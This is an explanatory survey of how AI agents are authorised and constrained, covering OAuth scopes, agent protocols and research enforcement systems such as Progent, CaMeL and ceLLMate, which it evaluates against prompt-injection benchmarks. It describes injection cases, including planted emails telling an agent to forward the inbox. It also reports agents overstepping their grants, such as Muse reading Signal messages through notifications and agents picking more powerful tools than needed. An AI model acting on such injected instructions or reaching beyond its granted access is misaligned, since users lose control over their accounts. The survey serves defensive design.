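| gmail.compose | Managing drafts and sending messages | Can't allow drafts alone |
| gmail.modify | Reading, writing, sending and moving messages to the trash | Lets the agent hide messages as well as read them |

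The closest fit is gmail.send, because the agent only needs to send one email and doesn't need to read any. But if the agent has to find the airline's confirmation in the inbox, it needs gmail.readonly, which lets it read every message. Gmail has no scope limited to mail from one sender, or to mail that arrives after the user grants access. A user who wants the agent to write drafts for review has a similar problem, since gmail.compose also allows sending. If such an agent offers a "drafts only" setting, its maker has to enforce it, because Google will accept a request to send.

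OAuth doesn't require scopes to be this broad. A scope is a short label, and the service decides what it means. Google Drive has one, drive.file, that covers only files the agent created or the user chose to open with it. But labels become awkward when a permission depends on details such as the sender, recipient or spending limit, because Google would need a separate label for every possible value.

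### Three limits on every request

A scope limits a program without defining what the user may do. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that the service holding the data still decides whether to allow each request. In a company, the employer's policy applies too. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a user may ask for something the policy forbids, and that a company may give an agent tools that some of the agent's users aren't allowed to use.

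An agent should therefore be able to take an action only if the user may take it, the grant allows it and the organisation's policy permits it. As a formula:

**allowed actions = U ∩ G ∩ P**

U is the set of things the user may do, G is what the grant allows, and P is what the organisation permits agents to do. The symbol ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in every set. Suppose Dana connects an agent to her work accounts:

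- U: read, send and delete mail; view the sales calendar
- G: read and send mail; view and edit the sales calendar
- P: read mail; view and edit calendars

The agent can read mail and view the sales calendar. It can't delete mail, because Dana didn't grant that permission, and it can't send mail, because the company doesn't let agents do so. It also can't edit the calendar, even though Dana ticked that box, because she can only view the calendar herself.

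The service needs to make this check on every request. If Dana changes teams on Friday and loses access to the sales calendar, the agent should lose access too, even though its token is still valid. When an agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second grant becomes another set in the formula, so each handoff can remove allowed actions but never add any.

Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that forbidding an agent from passing on its access backfires. An agent that can't delegate properly can still share its credential or relay another agent's requests, and the records then show the wrong party.

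### Extensions to OAuth

Several additions to OAuth make grants narrower or harder to misuse. One of them, token exchange, lets an agent present the user's token with its own credential and receive a new token that lists the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. The service can then cut off the agent without cutting off the user, and see which actions the agent took. But token exchange can also produce a token that lists no actor, so a service that supports the standard may still let the agent impersonate the user.

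Rich Authorization Requests replace the short label with a structured description, which can cover one action on one resource. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a broader permission in a product that Descope sells to websites, where a shopping agent can browse and place orders but can't access account settings or payment methods.

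An ordinary access token, like a cookie, works for anyone who holds it. Proof of possession ties the token to a cryptographic key that the agent keeps private. The agent signs a small proof of each request's address and type, and the service checks the signature against the key named in the token. A thief who copies the token without the key can't use it. Like ChatGPT's signatures, though, proof of possession doesn't protect against prompt injection.

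Users can also approve an action on a device the agent doesn't control. In another of Help Net Security's examples, an agent finds a flight overnight, holds the fare, and has a request sent to the customer's phone with the airline, times and total price. The agent gets permission to buy only after the customer approves. If the request appeared in a browser the agent controls, the agent could click "approve" itself. The identity company Proof adds a signature to this step. According to PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*, the user signs the exact terms on their own device, and the signature no longer matches if the agent later changes the amount or the recipient.

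Some tokens let a holder add limits but not remove them. Google researchers published one such design, macaroons, in 2014. It relies on a function called HMAC, which combines a key with some text to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can calculate the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The service starts with a secret key K:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, "Dana's calendar")
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")
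- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 6 p.m.")

The service gives the agent s₀ with the first piece of text. Before passing access to a helper, the agent calculates s₁ and s₂ and hands over only s₂ with all three pieces of text. The service can repeat the calculation from K to confirm that nobody has altered the limits. The helper could add another limit by calculating s₃, but to remove "expires at 6 p.m." it would need s₁, which it can't recover from s₂. The agent can therefore narrow a helper's access without asking the service for a new token.

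### The flight as a structured request

The grant for the flight could look like this as a Rich Authorization Request. In practice, the airline, calendar and mail service would each receive its own part. The standard defines the general format and the "type" and "actions" fields, while the other field names are invented.

```json
[
  { "type": "flight_booking",
    "actions": ["search", "buy"],
    "max_bookings": 1,
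    "max_total_usd": 399.99,
    "user_approval": "before_payment" },

  { "type": "calendar_event",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "max_events": 1,
    "guests": "none" },

  { "type": "email_message",
    "actions": ["send"],
    "recipient": "sam@office.example",
    "max_messages": 1,
    "content": "itinerary_template" }
]
```

The first "type" line shows the airline which set of rules to apply. The "actions" line allows only searching and buying, so the airline should refuse to change or cancel the user's other trips. The "max_bookings" line requires the airline to count the agent's bookings, which also prevents a second purchase if the connection fails and the agent tries again. The price line covers the total, including any bag or seat fees, and the last line requires the user's approval before the airline charges the card.

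In the calendar part, "create" doesn't include viewing, so the agent would need one more permission to check when the user is free. The agent can add one event, and the "guests" line stops it from emailing strangers through invitations. The mail part allows one message to one colleague, and the template prevents the agent from including a link to a fake login page.

No line allows the agent to read mail. The airline can return the itinerary to the agent when it confirms the purchase, so the agent doesn't have to search the inbox for it. This solves the earlier problem of granting access to a message that doesn't exist yet.

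If the request also included a departure date, the airline could reject a ticket for the wrong Friday. But a model that misread the user's message might put the wrong date in the request too, and then the check wouldn't help. Each service separately sets a lifetime for the token it issues.

The main obstacle is that services have to agree on what the fields mean. The standard lets an airline define "max_total_usd", but another airline could use a different name or offer no price limit.

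### A token that links user and agent

South and colleagues build their proposal on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth used by buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The user signs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there, which the agent's maker could do automatically. The agent then uses three tokens. An ID token identifies the user. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out the agent's permissions, when they expire and how to revoke them. Before granting access, a service checks that all three tokens are valid and belong together.

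They also use the example of buying a flight. The user would authorise the agent to buy from particular booking services, which would store the card and enforce a spending limit, so the user wouldn't have to put card details and a budget in the prompt.

Writing the permissions is harder. Ordinary software can reliably enforce structured rules, which work well for resources such as folders but less well for open-ended tasks. These rules can also grow long and differ between services. Plain language is easier for users, but a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things to different people. South and colleagues suggest that a model translate the user's words into structured rules, which the user then reviews. A user might write that the agent can use the "projectAlpha" directories but no financial folders, and the model would list the exact folders to allow and deny.

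This division of labour is sensible because the model helps write the rules but doesn't enforce them. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work, though. They acknowledge that users may miss errors and that a prompt injection could lead the model to write rules that allow too much. Their system could also require a separate sign-in at each service, and it would let the identity provider see which services the agent visits. Signed credentials that the agent carries would reduce this tracking, but the tools for revoking them are less mature.

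### Standards in progress

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to TechTarget's *MCP OAuth update adds security for personalized AI*, MCP adopted OAuth 2.1, a revised version of OAuth, in mid-2025 to replace a less secure system of fixed keys. An MCP server must reject tokens meant for a different server, and it must not forward the token it receives to another service.

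The release scheduled for November 25, 2025 added a way for a server to send the user a sign-in link without exposing sensitive data to the model. Its developers discussed the risk that malicious servers would use such links for phishing. Ibrahim and Li note that OAuth 2.1 does not change delegation or scopes. So an MCP connector to Gmail still has to choose from Gmail's scopes.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has received several drafts about agents. Anyone can submit a draft, so its presence on the IETF's website isn't an endorsement. The most notable author is Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes four modes of access, the simplest of which relies on the agent's identity. In a March version, *AAuth* (2026), each agent has its own cryptographic identity and signs every request. The March version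 presents the protocol as a complement to OAuth, which remains the right choice where fixed scopes and browser sign-ins work well. The July draft still listed its working group as "TBD".

Two other individual drafts are further from adoption. *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (Kumar, 2026) combines OAuth-style consent with online checks for revocation and a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) shares its initials with Meta's protocol but is a separate project. In Baur Software's design, an agent whose grant nobody renews first faces restrictions on making changes, then can only read, and finally loses access.

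In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could use existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, to identify and authorise AI agents, and asked for comments.

Other projects focus on identity. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* distinguishes proof that a human is present from proof that an agent has permission to act. In June, the internet company Cloudflare and several browser makers proposed a way to provide the first. Signed requests like those ChatGPT sends provide only part of the second, because they identify the agent but not what it is allowed to do. Estonia has moved to combine identity and permission by issuing agents with state-backed identity codes that let them view, edit or pay up to a limit.

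### The Personal Agent Protocol

Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI agents for customer service, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, on October 6, 2026. The protocol's website uses a hotel as an example of the levels of access between blocking an agent and giving it full access. Any agent could search for rooms, an agent whose user had signed in could see reservations, and booking a room would need the user's approval.

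A participating company publishes a file at a standard address on its website, listing its sign-in methods and the ways an agent can reach it. The agent can start as a guest. If it needs the user's account, the user signs in on the company's own page and chooses what access to grant. The company then issues a short-lived session token that lets the agent use the company's programming interfaces and talk to the company's own agent. The agent can also browse the website in the same session, using a cookie that lets the company apply the user's choices on each page, which an ordinary login cookie does not.

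A company may also let the agent sign in with the user's email and password. The company can still restrict that session because it knows an agent is calling, but the agent then holds a password that also works on the ordinary login page.

The first draft of Poppy, published on October 9, offered only read-only and write access, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) by poppy.md, an independent tracker. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* listed finer permissions among possible additions. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reported that OpenAI, Visa and 33 other companies had already joined the project as design partners.

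Version 1.0 followed in mid-November. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces a sample file in which a company defines its own scopes. One lets an agent see orders, another lets it change them, and a third covers saved addresses. The file also marks changes to orders as irreversible, and an agent could use that label to decide when to ask the user. But the scope for changing orders covers every order, so a user who wants the agent to return one jacket must also let it change their other purchases and bookings.

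Sierra says that every Shopify store now publishes a Poppy file automatically and that Muse looks for one on each site it visits. But when PyTorchKR checked three Shopify stores and Mercury, an online banking company, on November 17, all four files used version 0.4. An agent built only for version 1.0 can't use them.

Early uses also vary. Mercury lets agents check balances, sort expenses and request transfers, which go out only after passing the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets them look up fares and find existing bookings, but buying a ticket without leaving the conversation was still in development. Sierra lists the lender Synchrony as a live partner, although its own announcement says Synchrony is exploring how to use the protocol. Signed approvals and payments tied to them are planned but not yet available.

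Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta's Muse shop its shelves* describes Agent Profiles, Walmart's own form of partial grant, which give each agent a separate profile inside the customer's account. The customer can see which purchases the agent made, require approval or set a spending limit, and disable the agent at any time. Walmart can also tell Muse which brand of milk a customer usually buys without sharing the full purchase history. For many errands, this kind of answer would be safer than even a read-only scope, because the agent never receives the underlying records.

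### What a token can't settle

A token limits what an agent can do, but the service can't tell from it whether an action serves the user's purpose, for example whether the user wants a ticket to a particular city. South and colleagues suggest including a summary of the agent's goal in the delegation token, which could help a service direct the agent to the right page. The service would still have to judge whether a purchase fitted the goal, and it usually knows less about the user's plans than the agent does.

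Bucci and colleagues describe an agent that pays bills the day before they are due. It needs permission to move money, which it could also use to invest in a risky venture. A bank could remove most of this danger by limiting payments to companies the user already pays, without knowing the due dates. That works because the user can list the companies in advance. Setting limits in advance is harder for an agent that discovers what it needs as it works, and Ibrahim and Li point out that a token's contents stay fixed once the service issues it. They propose checking conditions during the task, such as whether the agent is still inside the company's network, but the service would have to support those checks.

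Narrow tokens also help only where services offer them. A shop with no interface for agents can't accept a narrow token, and some companies would rather block agents than build such an interface.

Even a well-designed token does little to limit an agent that has broader access to the same account some other way. Muse, for example, read Signal messages from notifications and screenshots instead of using its connector tool. Similarly, a user might give an agent a read-only token for a Google calendar and then let it work in a browser that is signed in to Google. If the agent can't delete an event with the token, it can open the calendar's web page and delete the event there.

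## How can limits be enforced when the service offers only a full login?

A service accepts any action that a full login allows, so other software has to enforce any narrower limit. This software usually sits between the agent and the service. It checks each action before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user.

In terms of the earlier formula, the check lets through only actions that are in both U (the set of things the user may do) and G (the grant). The check must run outside the model. It must also cover every route from the agent to the service, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation.

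### What a check can examine

Software can enforce a rule such as "email only this colleague" only if it can see the recipient at the point where it checks the action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys recent systems and compares where they intervene. The table applies four of these intervention points to the itinerary email from the flight errand.

| Where the check sits | What it can examine | A rule for the itinerary email | What it can't establish |
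|---|---|---|---|
| Click | A position on the screen or an element of the page | Cover the "Send" button | What the click will do, unless someone has described the page |
| Call to a specific tool | The tool's name and inputs | Allow the email tool to write only to the colleague | What the agent does elsewhere, such as in a browser |
| Web request | The address, the type of request and often its contents | Allow one "send message" request | Whether text on a page prompted the request |
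| Data flow | Where each piece of data came from | Refuse a recipient's address that came from a web page | Whether permitted text is misleading |

A click gives the check the least information. A command to send an email always means the same thing, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same command to click at certain coordinates could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

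### Progent: rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares every tool call with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the inputs. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. At first, the rules let the agent do nothing except search for that email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account, so the agent needs permission to read 20 emails, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. Once the agent has found the name, Progent tightens the last rule:

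**allow send_slack_msg when to = "alice"**

One of the 20 emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary.

A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since an attacker might mislead that model too, ordinary software compares the old rules with the new ones. If the new rules allow no calls that the old ones blocked, the change takes effect immediately. Otherwise, it needs approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

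Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% for an agent running on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office accounts and plants malicious instructions in the data. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without Progent.

These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion. When a person reviewed the first rules and each later expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. The first rules alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before it read anything untrusted. Progent also helped Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks, reducing its rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

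Other researchers got a worse security result when they retested Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran it on 629 AgentDojo attacks and 97 ordinary tasks. At least 20 of the attacks (3.2%) succeeded. Progent completed 59 of the tasks, the same number as the paper's own system. The retest used an adapted version of Progent, which may account for some of the difference from the original result.

Progent suits an agent that works through connectors. For such an agent, it could restrict the itinerary email to one recipient. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't yet handle agents that click on a screen.

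### AC4A: permissions on resources

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to the user's data instead of to the agent's tools. A permission combines a resource with an action, as in this one for a calendar:

**Year(2026)::Month(June), read**

The same permission applies whether the agent uses the calendar's programming interface or its web page. For the programming interface, the application's developer writes a function that lists the permissions each call requires. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing is left over. If an agent with access to January requests events from January 1 to February 15, the first half of February is left over, so AC4A blocks the call.

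A configuration file links parts of a web page to resources. Before the agent receives the page, AC4A puts dark boxes over the parts that the agent has no permission to use. A user could therefore make a calendar read-only in the browser as well as through a token.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent had permission to read the June calendar, so it could find a free date, but AC4A stopped it from opening July or adding an event on June 29. The agent could search for flights but could not book one until the user allowed that particular booking. AC4A then blocked it from reading the credit card. AC4A applies the same rules whether an agent oversteps by mistake or because of an attack.

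The demonstration shows that one set of permissions can work across both interfaces, but it doesn't show how many useful tasks those permissions would prevent. The only other case study was a game of tic-tac-toe, and neither measured task completion or attack rates.

Sharma and Grossman see maintaining the configuration files as the main practical limitation. They wrote one for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. Any part of a page that the file doesn't mention stays visible, so an omission can expose data.

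AC4A also has no conditions on price. To allow purchases below $200, an application would have to define "checkout under $200" as a separate resource. Because permissions last until the user removes them, permission to change one event on a date also lets the agent delete another event on the same date.

### ceLLMate: rules on web requests

When a click on a website places an order or deletes a file, the browser sends a request to the website's servers. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) enforces an agent's limits by checking these requests, because a request to place an order means the same thing even if the button moves.

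The check needs a list that translates requests into actions, which they call an agent sitemap. On their sitemap for Amazon, a certain type of request to a certain address means "PlaceOrder". A purchase rule can then refer to that action:

**allow PlaceOrder when totalAmount ≤ 50**

ceLLMate, which runs as a Chrome extension, reads the order total from Amazon's checkout page and keeps it until the browser sends the order. It can also count orders, so that the agent can't place two for $49 each.

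Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's security with 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site where programmers store code. They used scripts instead of trying to fool a model because the attacks in the available benchmark seldom worked on recent models. The user's task was to comment on a bug report, so the active rules allowed only reading and writing bug reports. ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts, including those that tried to delete projects or obtain access tokens. It made a series of page visits 7.25% to 15% slower, depending on the length of the sitemap.

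Meng and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks an agent could still finish. The closest evidence is a test in which models chose the rules for shopping tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly for 148 of 149 tasks, but when a rule also needed a value, such as a price limit, GPT-5.1 got both the rule and the value right in only 27 of 32 tasks. A missing permission would stop the agent partway, and a wrong value could block the intended purchase or allow one that is too expensive.

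This design could enforce the $400 flight limit on an airline's ordinary website without relying on the model to remember it, but someone would first have to write a sitemap for that website. Meng and colleagues wrote one for GitLab by hand, covering 51 functions, and hope websites will publish their own. Where a sitemap is missing or wrong, the agent is no safer than it would be without this design. A website willing to publish a sitemap might also be willing to issue narrow tokens, though a sitemap requires fewer changes to its systems.

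### CaMeL: rules on where data came from

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. A malicious email could supply the wrong address. A rule that allows one message to any address wouldn't prevent this, and the user can't name the right address in advance.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, handles this by keeping track of where the address came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the steps:

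1. One model reads the user's request, but no emails, and writes a short program: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and tags the address as having come from the email.
4. Before the program sends the message, the software applies a rule: **allow send_email only if the recipient is trusted**. If the address is unfamiliar, it can ask the user.

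The program is complete before either model reads the email, so an attacker can't add a step such as forwarding the inbox. The tags protect the data that passes between steps. Willison's earlier design also separated the two models but had no tags, so an attacker could still have changed the address.

CaMeL offers strong protection, but estimates of its effect on usefulness vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, quote a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. In the *SecureClaw* rerun, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about half as many as Progent.

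*SPA* (2026), a similar system, also plans before it reads. Without rules on data flow, it completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks, and four of 949 attacks succeeded. Adding the rules stopped those four attacks but reduced completion to 29.0%. The rule check rejected the plan in about half of the trials, usually because the plan would have used something the agent had read as an input to a more sensitive action. Many legitimate tasks require this, such as paying the amount on an emailed bill.

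Those figures show little benefit from the data rules, but how much the rules add depends on whether a test includes attacks that change the data and leave the plan alone. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without the rules and found that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful.

CaMeL also needs a description of each tool's output format, because it writes its program before it receives any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL was reasonably useful only with these descriptions. Developers have to write them only once for each set of tools, so this is a smaller problem than the rejected plans.

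Newer systems are designed to keep the protection while completing more tasks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes one that blocked all but one injection and was about as useful as CaMeL, without separate models for planning and reading. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security for its own system, Randori, with no loss of usefulness on the benchmark.

Data-flow rules can also reduce interruptions if the user would otherwise have to approve every important action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), an agent without such rules asked a person for approval 1.5 to 2.6 times as often as agents with them, while completing the same share of tasks. A version called Prudentia takes the rules into account when it plans, so it can choose steps that won't need approval. Running on OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without human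 help, compared with 24.3% for the basic agent.

CaMeL's method is harder to apply to an agent that works through a screen, because the first model has to plan for every page and pop-up without seeing any of them. Foerster and colleagues found that plans averaged about 52 lines of code on AgentDojo but 213 for computer tasks, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that the agent never used. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, their system completed 31 of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. It also used 1.88 times as much text as an unprotected agent. An attacker could no longer add steps to the plan, but false information on a page could still influence which fallback the agent took.

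### Chrome's limits on sites

Google has built a simpler limit into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from the first list, and may read, click and type on pages from the second. If a page embeds an advertisement from an origin on neither list, the agent doesn't receive the advertisement.

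The planning model can propose a new origin, but a separate gating function checks whether that origin is relevant to the task. This function doesn't read web pages, so it is harder for a malicious page to influence. Chrome also prevents the agent from opening web addresses the model has made up, because they could contain private information.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action that the planning model proposes. It receives a description of the action but no page content, and it vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. Parker says that CaMeL partly inspired this design. The critic is still a language model making a judgement, so it doesn't provide the same guarantee as a fixed rule.

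The first release had only the list of origins where the agent may both read and act. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, writes that Chrome restricts the agent to origins strictly relevant to the task, but doesn't mention whether it now keeps a separate read-only list. He adds that in companies, an agent can't reach data that the employee isn't authorised to access.

During the flight errand, Chrome's lists should keep the agent out of the user's bank account, even if the bank's website is open in another tab. They protect less inside the mailbox, because once webmail is on the second list, the agent can read, send and delete mail there, subject to the critic and to requests for confirmation. Meng and colleagues criticise the lists as too coarse for this reason. The lists can work across the whole web because Google doesn't need any website to write a sitemap. This account of the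 lists comes from Google's own descriptions, neither of which gives an attack success rate or a figure for lost tasks.

### Muse's isolated computer

Meta's Muse works on a separate virtual computer in the cloud for each user. Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta, explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. This account, like Google's, comes from the company that made the product.

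The virtual computer has two isolated parts. One part, which Meta calls the runtime cell, contains the agent, its tools and the user's working files. The other contains the security services and more sensitive data. Even full administrator rights inside the cell don't give the agent control of the rest of the machine. Programs outside the cell check the model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection.

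According to Sheasha, the agent never sees the user's real credentials, and all its outside communication passes through a gateway called the Sentinel, which the agent can't override. A gateway suits Muse because the agent can write its own connectors for new services. A list of approved tools couldn't include connectors that haven't been written yet, but their traffic still has to leave the computer through the gateway.

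Meta's bug bounty programme, now open to the public, pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Google pays up to $20,000 for breaches of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. Large rewards encourage people to look for flaws, but they don't show how many remain.

Muse read Signal messages in the Reuters tests from November, which exposed a different weakness. The tests involved data on the user's own devices, which are outside the isolated computer, so they don't show how well the Sentinel controls what Muse does from the cloud.

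### Why hiding a password doesn't narrow a login

Muse keeps credentials from its model. Google and Anthropic do the same with password managers, and Parker adds that Chrome prompts the user before it signs in with a stored password.

If the model never receives the password, it can't type it into a fake login page or repeat it in an email. An attacker who fools the agent therefore can't use the password later from another computer or try it on the user's other accounts.

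Keeping the password in a separate program does not limit what the agent can do once it is logged in. An agent asked to book a trip could also cancel an old one. To prevent this, the program that holds the credential also has to control how the agent uses it. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credential, compares the request with the approval, carries out the operation and gives the agent the result without giving it access to the session. This works only for operations the custodian can interpret, so it also needs a description of what each service can do.

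### Where enforcement breaks down

ceLLMate gets around the ambiguity of clicks by examining web requests, but desktop programs have no equivalent. Foerster and colleagues note that an agent working across a whole computer also uses system dialogs and ordinary applications, where there may be no web request to examine. Some websites are difficult too, because they exchange a continuous stream of updates in a private format.

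*SPIDES*, the system for controlling information flow in browser agents, is more cautious. It always lets the agent look at a page, but it restricts clicking and typing according to the site and the source of the data. It can be hard to tell whether a browser is signed in to a site, so *SPIDES* treats the user as possibly signed in to every site on their trusted list. This avoids missing an open session but is likely to restrict some harmless clicks.

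A check also can't detect what a service does after it accepts a request. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a calendar whose developer says that a call reads only January when it reads into February. AC4A would enforce the wrong limit because it can't independently test the claim. Even when a limit is accurate, an agent can learn more than the user expects. If one of this week's events is marked "weekly", an agent with access to only this week can infer that the event will happen again next week.

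Timing causes a similar problem. Zhou and Zhang point out that a queued message may go out after the user has withdrawn approval. A check of only the first request would miss this.

The hardest cases involve actions that are harmless alone but harmful together, such as reading a medical letter and then emailing a colleague. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a check that records what an agent has done during a session and rejects prohibited combinations. In an interactive AgentDojo test, the check reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points, much less than the data-flow rules in *SPA* did. But it can reject only combinations that someone has thought to prohibit in advance.

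An agent can leak private information from one website to another without copying any data. *AgentTell* (2026) studied agents that learn something private on one site and then act on it at another, with no attacker giving instructions. Personal attributes and account settings leaked most often in the tests. In one example, an agent that knows the user belongs to a union picks the option for union members on a second site, and that site's log records the choice. A rule about copied text wouldn't block this, because the agent only clicked an option open to it. Starting each errand with an empty history wouldn't help either if one errand needs both websites.

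## Who decides which permissions a task needs, and when must the agent ask?

Software can restrict an agent to a list of permissions, but somebody has to write the list. A user who asks for a flight under $400 states a goal and lets the agent decide how to reach it. The agent might find a free date by reading the calendar or by asking the user. After booking, it might copy the itinerary from the airline's confirmation page or search the inbox for it. These methods need different permissions, and the user's request doesn't specify which to use.

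The agent may also learn partway through that it needs something else, such as a passport number. Zhou and Zhang argue that the first grant should let the agent explore while limiting what it can do next. They also distinguish information from authority. A company directory can supply a colleague's address, for example, but an email saying that the user has agreed to a $900 ticket can't authorise the purchase.

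Agents tend to take more power than they need when they choose for themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of them chose a more powerful tool than the task needed in more than 30% of cases.

### Writing rules from the request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a separate language model writes the rules before the agent starts work. This model is given the user's request, descriptions of the agent's tools, and trusted context, which is information an attacker can't easily alter. In the prototype, the trusted context included the date, the user's name, email addresses, and the names of files and folders. It excluded the text of emails, where an attacker could hide instructions. Ordinary software then checks each of the agent's actions against the rules,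 much as Progent does.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent emails about work. The rules let the agent send mail from Alice's account if the recipient's address is at her company and the subject line contains "urgent", and they forbid it to delete anything. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English, so a person can check that the rule does what the reason describes. These checks matter because small errors are easy to make. For example, a rule that accepts any address containing "@work.com" would also accept eve@work.com.example.net.

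Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email. Without any rules, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. With Conseca it completed 12.0, about the same as under a fixed rule that allowed everything except deletion (12.2). It completed none under a fixed rule against changing anything.

The researchers also planted an email that asked for copies of messages about security flaws. Without rules, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to do whatever urgent emails asked. The model had to write that task's rules without knowing what the emails asked for, because reading them would have let their senders influence the rules.

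The flight errand suits Conseca better. The user has already named the price limit and the colleague, so the model can put both into the rules before the agent reads anything.

### Finding the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's plan instead. The agent lists the calls it intends to make to each service, and a solver works out the smallest set of OAuth scopes that would allow them. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks for them. The user can allow a scope once, for the current session or permanently, or refuse it.

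The solver's problem is:

**minimise the sum of cost(s) × x(s), so that the chosen scopes cover every planned call**

Here x(s) is 1 if MiniScope requests scope s and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a scope is the number of methods, or types of request, that it allows.

Suppose the agent booking the flight intends to search Gmail for the airline's confirmation, read it and send it to the colleague. Gmail had 79 methods in the data from Zhu et al. The other numbers below are invented.

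| Scopes requested | Do they cover the plan? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.send | No, the agent couldn't find the itinerary | 1 |
| gmail.readonly and gmail.send | Yes | 30 + 1 = 31 |
| gmail.modify | Yes | 50 |
| Full access | Yes | 79 |

MiniScope would request the second option, which lets the agent read the whole mailbox. If the agent planned to copy the itinerary from the airline's website instead, it would need only gmail.send, at a cost of 1. But MiniScope minimises the permissions for the plan it receives and doesn't look for a better one, so a careless plan leads to a much broader request to the user. MiniScope also can't restrict the agent to emailing one colleague, because Gmail has no scope for that.

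A solver still chooses scopes better than a language model does. When Zhu and colleagues gave models the same plans and the list of scopes, three leading commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. MiniScope made the agent 1–6% slower. The plans came from synthetic requests, so the results don't show how often real users would face each kind of request.

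Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on connectors already in use and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete emails, even though ChatGPT described it as read-only. This was in December 2025, and OpenAI may have changed the connector since.

Counting the methods a scope allows is a rough way to measure its power. Google Calendar has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events on the user's own calendars. Both allow the same methods, so MiniScope treats them as equivalent, although most people would much rather share the public events.

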